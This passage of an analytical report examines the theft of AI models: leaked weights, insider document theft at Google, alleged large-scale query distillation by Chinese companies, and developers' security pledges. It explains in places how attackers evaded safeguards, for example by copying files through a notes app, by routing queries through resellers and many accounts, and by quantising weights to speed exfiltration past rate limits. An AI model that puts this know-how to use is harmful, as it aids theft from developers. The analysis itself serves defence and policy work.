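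MITRE has also added a rating of how far each method has progressed from research to actual use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a method as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in realistic tests, and "realized" if it has worked in real attacks. ATLAS now lists query extraction as realized and two attacks on the privacy of training data as only feasible. It also lists removing AI files or related information by ordinary hacking as realized, but that entry covers data and other material as well as weights, so the rating does not show that anyone has stolen a model this way.

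The ATLAS entry on intellectual property theft describes the result as "economic harm to the victim organization", because the thief can use the model without paying its owner. Since October 2023, ATLAS has had separate entries for harm to users and to society, but the theft entry mentions neither kind of harm.

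## Leaks, break-ins and prosecutions

Between October 2022 and January 2024, people posted the weights of three companies' models online without permission. Only one of these leaks began with a break-in. The best-known thefts from frontier developers, at OpenAI and Google, involved internal discussions and engineering documents rather than weights. In 2026, US officials accused six Chinese companies of using query extraction on a huge scale.

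### Three leaks of weights

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. In October 2022, days after it launched an image generator, someone broke into its account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and into other places where it kept its code. The stolen files soon spread through file-sharing networks and the anonymous message board 4chan. They included the image models, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the generator without a subscription.

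NovelAI's parent company, Anlatan, tried to have the copies removed. In a takedown notice that GitHub filed under 30 November, it complained about a user whose page linked to the leaked software and reproduced some of the company's server code (Anlatan, 2022). It had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before, and it also listed 23 of other people's copies of the page. GitHub could delete the links, but it had no control over the file-sharing networks or the computers of people who had already downloaded the weights. Anlatan did not explain in the notice how it would prevent another breach.

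NovelAI explained in a technical post that it had built the stolen model by modifying the architecture and training of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights were already public. The leak therefore gave away the company's improvements, which were what its customers were paying for.

Meta's LLaMA leaked without a break-in, because Meta was already giving the weights to outsiders. In February 2023 it announced four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan. Another person suggested adding the link to the instructions on Meta's GitHub page to save bandwidth. Whoever leaked the files probably had approved access or got them from someone who did.

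Meta had some copies taken down but told reporters it still thought its release strategy balanced openness and responsibility well. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. A Stanford team spent less than $600 retraining the smallest one to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Anyone with the leaked file could have done the same, including for harmful purposes.

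In June 2023, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. In July, Meta released Llama 2 with looser restrictions, so that almost anyone could download it and most businesses could use it commercially. A similar leak would then have mattered little, but the release did not address the senators' worry about misuse.

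A model that leaked from Mistral, a French developer, in January 2024 was also built on Llama 2. An anonymous user posted it under the name "miqu", and people who tried it noticed that it resembled Mistral's models. In tests by enthusiasts, it matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most measures, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

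Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the leak. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked file contained a quantised version of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Quantising a model stores each weight with less precision to save space.

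Mensch also said the file was watermarked. Mistral could have traced the leak if it had marked each customer's copy differently, but Mensch did not say whether it had. A leaked file is easier to trace than a distilled copy, which the watermarks tested by Liu and colleagues failed to trace. Mensch did not publicly demand the file's removal, and joked that the person who posted it "might consider attribution".

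In 2024, RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, or arguably two. The first is most likely LLaMA, since Meta had reported that LLaMA's largest version was competitive with the best models then described in research papers. The arguable second could be Miqu, which performed well but which Mistral already considered old. NovelAI's model is the hardest of the three to count as a leading model because it was adapted from a public one.

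### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the design of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two anonymous sources. It reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. According to the newspaper, they decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

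Messages about a model's design might save a competitor months of failed experiments, even though they are not enough to run the model. They may also help someone plan a later theft, for example by revealing which employees have access to the weights. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how useful these messages were.

After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it and disputed his description of the company's security. The company told the Times that it had addressed the incident before he joined, but the newspaper did not report what OpenAI changed.

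The weights clause in California's later law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion, because the hacker took no weights and nobody was hurt.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains and runs AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) accused him of uploading more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets in them into seven categories:

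| Part of the data centre | Hardware categories | Software categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself | 2 | 1 |
| GPUs, the AI chips that it buys | 1 | 1 |
| A custom network card for moving data quickly | 1 | 1 |

None of the categories covered model weights. Ding took documents about how to build and run a supercomputer for AI. A company with these documents would still need chips, money, data and engineers to train a model. But good designs could help it train many models, whereas stolen weights would give it only one.

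Ding had legitimate access to the documents. He copied their contents into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors wrote that this helped him "evade immediate detection". The method would not have worked for the weights of a large model, which are far too big to paste into a notes app, so the case doesn't show that Google would have missed someone copying weights.

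Google had many of the usual protections. It restricted the documents to employees who needed them, logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and had staff and software look for suspicious activity. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use somewhere else, an alert was supposed to go to the security team. The indictment gives this timeline:

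| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading files |
| June 2022 | A Chinese start-up, Rongshu, emails him about becoming its chief technology officer |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of the first series of uploads |
| By 30 May 2023 | He founds his own company in China, Zhisuan |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files while in China, which Google detects |
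| 8 December 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of his presentation, locks his laptop, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing |

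Google discovered the first uploads more than 19 months after they began, although the evidence was in its own network history. On 8 December, an employee admitted copying files to a personal account, but the indictment records no search of his history until three weeks later. News about the investor conference, rather than an alert about the files, prompted that search.

A colleague had also helped hide Ding's absence by scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December while Ding was in China. Google discovered this by checking security camera footage after becoming suspicious. The indictment describes the safeguards in place at the time, but not any that Google added afterwards.

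The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) originally charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors later raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which required them to prove that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. As evidence, they cited his application to a Chinese talent programme and a presentation that quoted a passage encouraging domestic innovation from China's 2023 rules on generative AI.

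At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

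On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which made up half of the verdict, but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He wrote that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

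Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

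Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, an investment firm that had accepted Zhisuan into its start-up programme, along with three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds.

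The case is therefore strong evidence that an employee could take valuable documents from a frontier developer over many months. It is much weaker evidence of spying by the Chinese state, though prosecutors presented it that way after the verdict.

### Six companies accused of distillation

American developers began making detailed accusations of query extraction early in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

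In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies named six companies: the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they described these campaigns:

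| Company | Period | Models queried | What the company gained, according to the agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training data for R1 and V3, including reasoning, writing and legal tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training data for Kimi K2 and K3, including software engineering and maths |
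| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Better coding and customer service dialogue |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Better reasoning and coding in M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Better coding and agent abilities in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Billions of tokens of data from GPT-5.5 |

The agencies wrote that the companies had evaded American developers' regional restrictions through "transfer stations", resellers that pass on queries and conceal who sent them. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2024 that attackers could spread their queries across accounts.

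The agencies give too little evidence for outsiders to verify their conclusions. They list the models and abilities that DeepSeek and Moonshot targeted, but do not explain how they identified the customers behind the queries. Some of this information may be secret, and publishing it could help the companies hide better.

Some of the dates also do not fit. The agencies list models they say DeepSeek queried between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in July, August and late September 2025, too late to have helped train the original R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both its models in 2025, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot could have run it without using OpenAI's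 servers. These mistakes make the lists an unreliable guide to which model was trained on which, though they do not refute the accusations.

A larger claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies put the total for all six at billions of tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion would be less than a tenth of one percent of the data for that one model. The companies must therefore have done most of their training on other material. But small amounts of well-chosen text can make a large difference late in training, as Stanford's experiment with LLaMA showed, so the volume alone does not show how much the companies depended on distillation.

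The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research or experiments with data. Anyone who took it for the full cost of developing V3 had misread it, whether or not DeepSeek used distillation.

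DeepSeek had responded to similar suspicions in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but denied including them deliberately. This might explain some resemblance between the models, but not organised querying through false accounts. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations in the April memo baseless, according to Particle News' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale distillation to copy US AI models*. Both responses predate the agencies' list, so neither addresses its details.

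American developers had already tightened access after DeepSeek's early campaigns. According to ASIS International, a House of Representatives committee found in April that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad. The agencies now advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share information with one another and with cloud companies, and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

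Sharing information is probably the most promising of these measures, because it could reveal a campaign spread across several companies. Altering answers is riskier, because a developer that suspects the wrong customer would sell worse answers to an honest one. The agencies also reported that the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Libon and colleagues had found that simple cleaning could undo much of the damage from a related defence.

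### Whether distillation is theft

Journalists described the September accusations in stronger terms than the agencies did. Defense One headlined its article *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), and CyberScoop reported that the government was accusing the companies of distilling models "illegally". In their summary, the agencies called the campaigns malicious and the access unauthorised, and said the companies had violated developers' terms of use. They also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique.

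American trade secret law could support either side in a dispute over distillation. It forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation, but it does not count reverse engineering as improper. A customer who buys a product and works out how it functions is normally within the law, and a company accused of distillation could argue that it did this. The argument is weaker if the company lied about its identity or location to become a customer. Ding could not make this argument, because he copied internal documents that Google never sold.

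Copyright is unlikely to help developers much, since the US Copyright Office does not register text written entirely by a machine. That leaves contract law. Developers' terms generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, but an American company would struggle to enforce those terms against a company in China that had bought access through a reseller.

Developers trained their own models on books, articles and websites without asking most of the owners, and many authors and publishers have sued them for it. A developer can consistently argue that learning from public text is lawful but lying to get round an access restriction is not. It is harder to argue that training a model on someone's text is theft only when the text came from the developer's own model.

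If model theft means obtaining a working copy without the owner's consent, the campaigns meet the consent condition, but it is less clear whether they produced a copy. The agencies claim that distillation made development faster and cheaper, not that Kimi K3 or R1 behaves like a duplicate of Claude or GPT. "Unauthorised training data" may describe what the companies obtained better than "stolen model" does.

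The harm to the public is the same whether or not distillation is called theft. Kratsios warned that foreign companies could strip out security protections when they distilled a model, according to ASIS International. A company that trains its own model on another model's outputs has no obligation to make it refuse the same requests.

### Thefts missing from the record

The NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu leaks became public because someone posted the files. People who do this usually want to share a model or embarrass its owner. A competitor or an intelligence service would have good reason to keep the weights to itself, so these leaks are poor evidence of how often such thieves succeed.

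Developers may also keep a theft quiet. OpenAI kept an intrusion quiet for more than a year, and the public learned of it only because two people talked to a newspaper. In other cases the developer may not know about the theft. Google had a security team, a system for monitoring data transfers and records complete enough to reconstruct what Ding had done, but it still took 19 months to find the first uploads. A smaller company without such records might never have found them.

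Several of the thieves had authorised access. Ding was an employee, the person who leaked miqu worked for a customer, and the LLaMA files had gone out to approved researchers. Better defences against outside hackers would not have prevented these cases. The cases do not show that insiders commit most thefts, because insiders are easier to identify. Google could check Ding's laptop, badge and travel, while a skilled outside group may leave no traceable evidence.

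No public case involves a foreign government copying the weights of a frontier model. That could mean no government has managed it, or that one has and nobody noticed or disclosed it.

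## What leading developers pledged and disclosed from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House they would protect the weights of their next, more powerful models. Over the next two years, leading developers described their security in more detail and began to base it on how much harm a stolen model could do. Outsiders could verify little of this, and the companies often described safeguards already in use together with ones they were still building.

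### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight commitments, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made that July. In the third, each company promised to:

- treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property
- limit access to people whose jobs require it
- run a programme to detect insider threats (people who misuse legitimate access), consistent with how it protects its most valuable trade secrets
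- store and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment"

The wording left the companies a lot of freedom. It did not specify which attackers an "appropriately secure" environment should keep out. The insider programme only had to match the company's protection of its other secrets, so a company that guarded those poorly could have kept this promise by guarding its weights just as poorly. The clause did not cover query extraction.

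The commitments also applied only to models more powerful than those already released, which included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington national security think tank, pointed out that this excluded every new model no more capable than GPT-4. The limit makes some sense for the promise to test models before release, which is impossible for models already on the market, but less for the promise to protect weights, which can be stolen at any time. OpenAI could have neglected GPT-4's weights without breaking its promise, though it had strong commercial reasons to protect them.

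In September, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability also joined, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Most of them were unlikely to build anything more powerful than GPT-4, so under the July wording they would have promised almost nothing. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore applied the September promises to any model more powerful than the best one the company had already produced. This was a much lower threshold for small developers, but their existing models were still exempt.

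No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The law firm Proskauer noted in *Busy Week in AI* (2023) that the commitments had no enforcement mechanism, although the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might investigate a company that lied about complying. A company would have risked more by making a specific false claim about its security than by saying nothing.

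The companies intended their promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify whose regulations would count, so a company could argue that the European Union's security requirement or California's law has now replaced its promise, or that only a federal law could do so. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, but the executive order that followed in October 2023 required only reports on security.

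### Two-party control and a chain of custody

Four days after the White House announcement, Anthropic explained what it thought developers should actually do. The main recommendation in Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) was two-party control, a rule that nobody can reach a sensitive system without a second person's approval. It works like this:

1. No employee has permanent access to the systems that matter most.
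2. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague for it and gives a business reason.
3. If the colleague approves, the engineer gets access for a limited time.
4. When the time runs out, the engineer has to ask again.

Anthropic wanted developers to apply two-party control to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. It compared the rule to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and noted that large technology companies already used it to defend against insiders and the most advanced attackers. It thought even a young company without a large budget could adopt it.

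Two-party control makes a single stolen password or dishonest employee much less dangerous, because an intruder who takes over an engineer's account still has to persuade somebody else to approve the request. The protection is weaker if colleagues approve requests out of habit or if two people work together. A thief can sometimes find a helper, as Linwei Ding did at Google when a colleague scanned his badge to hide his absence. Two-party control over weights would not have stopped Ding, because he took documents that he needed for his work.

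Anthropic also recommended building models according to two existing standards for secure software. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US standards agency NIST, is a set of practices for writing and maintaining software with fewer security flaws. Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) covers how a finished program was produced, including what went into it and which system built it. Anthropic argued that models are produced and deployed in almost the same way as software, so most of both standards would apply to them.

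Used together, the standards would give each model a chain of custody, a record linking the model running on a server to the company that developed it. This helps detect tampering or substitution, because the changed model would not match the record. It does less to prevent theft, since a stolen copy works just as well without the record. The standards help against theft mainly by leaving fewer flaws for an intruder to exploit.

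To spread these practices, Anthropic suggested that the government make them a condition of its contracts. A 2021 executive order had done this for ordinary software, and suppliers had invested heavily to keep their federal business. Many AI developers rent computers from the same few cloud companies, so Anthropic expected requirements for those companies to affect most of the industry, even before regulation. It also wanted the government to treat AI developers somewhat like banking and other critical infrastructure, where companies and public agencies share information about attackers.

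Anthropic had not finished adopting the practices it recommended. It wrote that it was "in the process of implementing" them, but it gave no completion date and did not describe its progress.

### What six companies told the British government

The next disclosures came in October 2023, before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. The UK government had asked leading developers to publish their policies in nine areas, including the security of model weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

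This table separates the measures that each company described as already in use from those it planned or promised:

| Company | In use | Planned or promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Access by job need, monitoring for insider threats, logged entry to data centres | Nothing specific to weights |
| Anthropic | Nothing in the response itself, which refers readers to a blog post | Two-party control, SSDF and SLSA, all under way |
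| Google DeepMind | Round-the-clock monitoring, an insider-threat team, red teams | Stronger barriers against copying weights that pose significant misuse risks |
| Meta | Computing environments secured according to a project's sensitivity, insider-threat detection | Access by job need, an insider programme and a secure environment for future frontier models |
| Microsoft | Encrypted weights, stricter controls for highly capable models | Nothing specific to weights |
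| OpenAI | Weights shared only with Microsoft, outside audits and break-in tests | Further investment in protecting weights |

Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains one of the longest answers on security, but most of it describes the company's cloud business. Amazon wrote that the same protections covered its Titan models "including their weights", and described no extra ones. It had a two-person rule that required a second engineer to inspect any code before it was added. This rule is narrower than the control Anthropic recommended because it governs software changes, not access to weights. Amazon also employed former law enforcement officers to investigate suspected insiders.

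Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* was the shortest answer, at a few sentences, and refers readers to a blog post for details of the company's practices. Anthropic had published a much fuller list of planned measures the month before in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Google DeepMind (2023) expected more attempts to steal frontier models as they became more powerful. It reported that it trained and stored its models on Google's own systems, where a dedicated team watched for insider threats. Ding's uploads had by then gone unnoticed for more than a year, so even an accurate report of having such a team did not show that the team was catching insiders.

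Of the six developers, only Microsoft (2023) stated directly that it encrypted weights in storage and while moving them between machines, and it qualified this with "where applicable". As with the phone apps that Sun and colleagues studied, encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running, but an intruder in a data centre has a harder task than someone who owns the phone. Microsoft also applied stricter controls to highly capable models but did not explain what the controls were.

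OpenAI (2023) shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, its technology partner, and gave everyone else access through an API. The security of GPT-4 therefore depended on both companies, and Microsoft asked readers to consider the two companies' responses together. OpenAI had also passed a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, in which an outside accountant checks whether a company's security controls worked over several months. The audit is useful evidence that the controls exist, but it does not measure whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service.

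In its response to the government, OpenAI did not mention that a hacker had got into its internal messaging systems earlier that year. The government had asked for policies and practices, not past incidents, so OpenAI had answered the question. But readers could not tell how well the safeguards had worked.

None of the six companies disclosed how many people could access its model weights or how many copies of them existed. Those numbers would have helped outsiders judge the risk of theft without helping thieves much.

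The British government published its own list of security practices at the same time, in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). The list has eight categories, ranging from secure suppliers to plans for responding to an attack. Some of the practices go beyond what the companies described. The government suggested that a developer's board take responsibility for security and that the company screen temporary and contract workers as well as permanent staff. It also recommended that developers address query extraction by testing how well their models resist "model stealing" and by logging inputs.

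The government did not require any of this, and called the list a potential menu for a very small number of companies. The list included practices already in use and ideas still under discussion, and the government warned that some might prove unworkable.

### Meta's case for publishing weights

Unlike the other developers, Meta published the weights of its main language models. Meta's *AI safety policies for safety summit* repeated the White House promises about unreleased weights almost word for word, in the future tense. Meta also argued that publishing weights could make AI safer. It had released more than a thousand models and other tools over ten years, and thousands of outside developers had helped find and fix problems in them.

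This was a reasonable argument for the models Meta had at the time. Before releasing Llama 2, the company tested whether the model could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and described the findings as "marginal". If a model adds little to what criminals can already do, keeping it secret does little to protect the public, and researchers and small companies lose the chance to study and adapt it.

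Meta (2024) added a national security argument in a submission to the US government the following March. The company expected the United States to benefit if developers around the world built on American technology, and reported that federal agencies were already building tools on Llama 2. A country that keeps its best models closed may let others set the standard. The popularity of Chinese open models since then has made this argument more persuasive.

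The argument for publishing weights weakens as models become more dangerous, because nobody can recall published weights or stop people from removing a model's safety training. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that a dangerous model might never pass a safety test that allowed testers to modify the weights.

Like the other companies, Meta accepted that developers should keep some models' weights secret, but it disagreed with them about which ones. To make that choice, a developer needs a way to judge when a model has become so dangerous that outsiders must not get its weights.

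### Matching security to a model's dangers

Anthropic had proposed one in September 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which it adapted from the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each level has its own rules for releasing a model and for storing its weights:

| Level | What the model can do | Whom the security should stop |
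| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | Nobody in particular |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be much use | Opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a basic ability to act on its own | Most attackers without state backing; states should face significant expense |
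| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2.

Because a thief could retrain a stolen model, Anthropic's policy classes a model as ASL-3 if it already has the dangerous abilities or could gain them through further work costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost. A model that refuses to discuss biological weapons can therefore still be ASL-3 if it contains the knowledge. For GPT-4, 1 percent of the training cost that RAND reported would be $780,000, more than a thousand times what the Stanford team had spent on retraining LLaMA.

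Developers cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so Anthropic added a safety margin. It promised to test a model each time its "effective compute", the amount of computing used in training adjusted for better training methods, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the danger threshold. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the threshold. The margin works only if the tests detect the warning signs, and Anthropic admitted that designing such tests was difficult.

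Anthropic promised to pause training if a test gave a warning and the security for the next level was not ready. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. This commitment was much stronger than the one to the White House, because poor security would stop the company from building its next product.

The appendix lists security measures for both levels, which Anthropic drew from RAND's forthcoming report and its authors' advice. At ASL-2 they include strict rules on copying weights within the company's network and monitoring for customers who try to distil the model. At ASL-3 they become much more demanding:

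- employees work with weights through controlled interfaces and cannot simply download them
- sensitive actions need more than one person's approval
- staff computers run only approved software
- each set of login details allows a limited number of queries
- a permanent red team looks for weaknesses, including ones an insider could exploit
- decoy systems, known as honeypots, reveal intruders who touch them

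Anthropic's limits on queries and monitoring for distillation indicate that it was considering theft through a model's outputs as well as theft of the weight file. Most other pledges from 2023 dealt only with the weight file.

Anthropic still judged its own compliance. It appointed an official to report to its board every quarter on how well it was following the policy. It could change the policy with the board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body it had set up. It promised to publish any change before acting on it, so outsiders could see if it weakened a rule but could not stop it. California's law now makes such frameworks enforceable, though developers can still rewrite them.

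### OpenAI and Google DeepMind add detail

OpenAI became more specific in May 2024, when its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six measures to complement existing security. The first was trusted computing for AI chips, which would keep weights encrypted until they reached a chip authorised to run them. This would address the weakness in Microsoft's encryption, much as a secure area of a phone's processor could protect the models in apps. Chip makers would have to build much of the technology, so this was a proposal for the industry rather than a description of OpenAI's own systems.

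OpenAI's later post, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, outlined the security already in place on the supercomputers that train its models. A system called AccessManager gave researchers only the access they needed, and only for a limited time. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, more than one person had to approve access to unreleased weights, and OpenAI restricted the traffic leaving the systems that held them. It also had ways of detecting theft that it chose not to disclose.

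This disclosure was a clear advance on OpenAI's answer to the British government, which did not mention shared approval or limits on outgoing traffic. It is unclear whether OpenAI had added these controls in the meantime or had only decided to disclose them. OpenAI was sensible to keep its detection methods secret, because a thief who knew them could try to avoid them, but the secrecy also meant that customers and governments had to take OpenAI's word for how well they worked.

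Google DeepMind told the British government in October 2023 that it was exploring a system of risk categories similar to Anthropic's levels. Before training a model, the company would assign it a category by comparing it with earlier models. It would then watch for unexpected abilities during training and require stricter security for the riskier categories. An expert committee could later relax the rules for a particular model.

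Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework graded security from level 0, ordinary industry practice, to level 4. Critics objected that this put the company's current security at the bottom of its own scale. The label alone is weak evidence of poor security, because any scale needs a lowest level, and Google DeepMind had described monitoring, red teams and insider-threat staff that few companies could match. But the critics had a point about the future, because if ordinary practice was the lowest of five levels, Google needed much stronger security before it could safely hold the models for which it had reserved the highest.

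### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

In the same month, governments and companies met in Seoul for a second AI summit. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Mistral, Samsung, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They repeated the White House promise to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. They also agreed to publish, before a summit in France the following February, a framework explaining what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it.

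The Seoul commitments extended the American pledge to companies in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Like the original, they were voluntary and covered only what a company did with its own weights. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, is one of six companies that US agencies accused in 2026 of distilling American models. Even if the accusation is true, Zhipu did not break its promise about weights, which was only to protect its own.

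Amazon published its framework in early 2025, citing the Seoul commitments. It defines "critical capability thresholds" as levels of ability at which a model could seriously endanger the public, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, its developers must apply suitable safeguards. Linking safeguards to a model's danger was a change from 2023, when Amazon had described one security standard for all its models.

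Meta, which had argued most strongly for publishing weights, changed even more. Its 2025 framework included a category of "critical risk", for which it would stop development and keep the model secret. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, only a small number of experts would have access, and Meta would guard against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

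The second half of that sentence weakens the first. Under the framework, Meta could decide that some protections cost too much, even for a model dangerous enough to make Meta stop developing it. Such a model would presumably be worth protecting at almost any price.

Anthropic put its ASL-3 rules into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and described the step as a precaution. Anthropic reported that its new security measures included two-party authorisation, control over the software on staff computers and a formal process for approving changes to its systems. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights.

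This last measure relies on the size of the file. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the limit is one million bits per second (a rate invented for this example). Copying the file would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, and the security team would have that long to notice. An intruder could speed this up by quantising the weights first, as someone had done with the Mistral model that leaked. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the time to about 23 days, with some loss of quality.

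The limit protects only against copying over the network, so someone who could walk out with a storage device would avoid it. It also has little effect on query extraction, because the answers sent to paying customers are meant to leave the network and contain very little data.

Two-party control appeared on this list almost two years after Anthropic first recommended it. The company wrote in 2023 that it had begun using the practice, and may have applied it to some systems long before the list appeared. Still, the delay suggests that applying the rule throughout a growing company was harder than the original post implied. Anthropic expected its first version of the ASL-3 measures to be imperfect and planned to keep correcting it.

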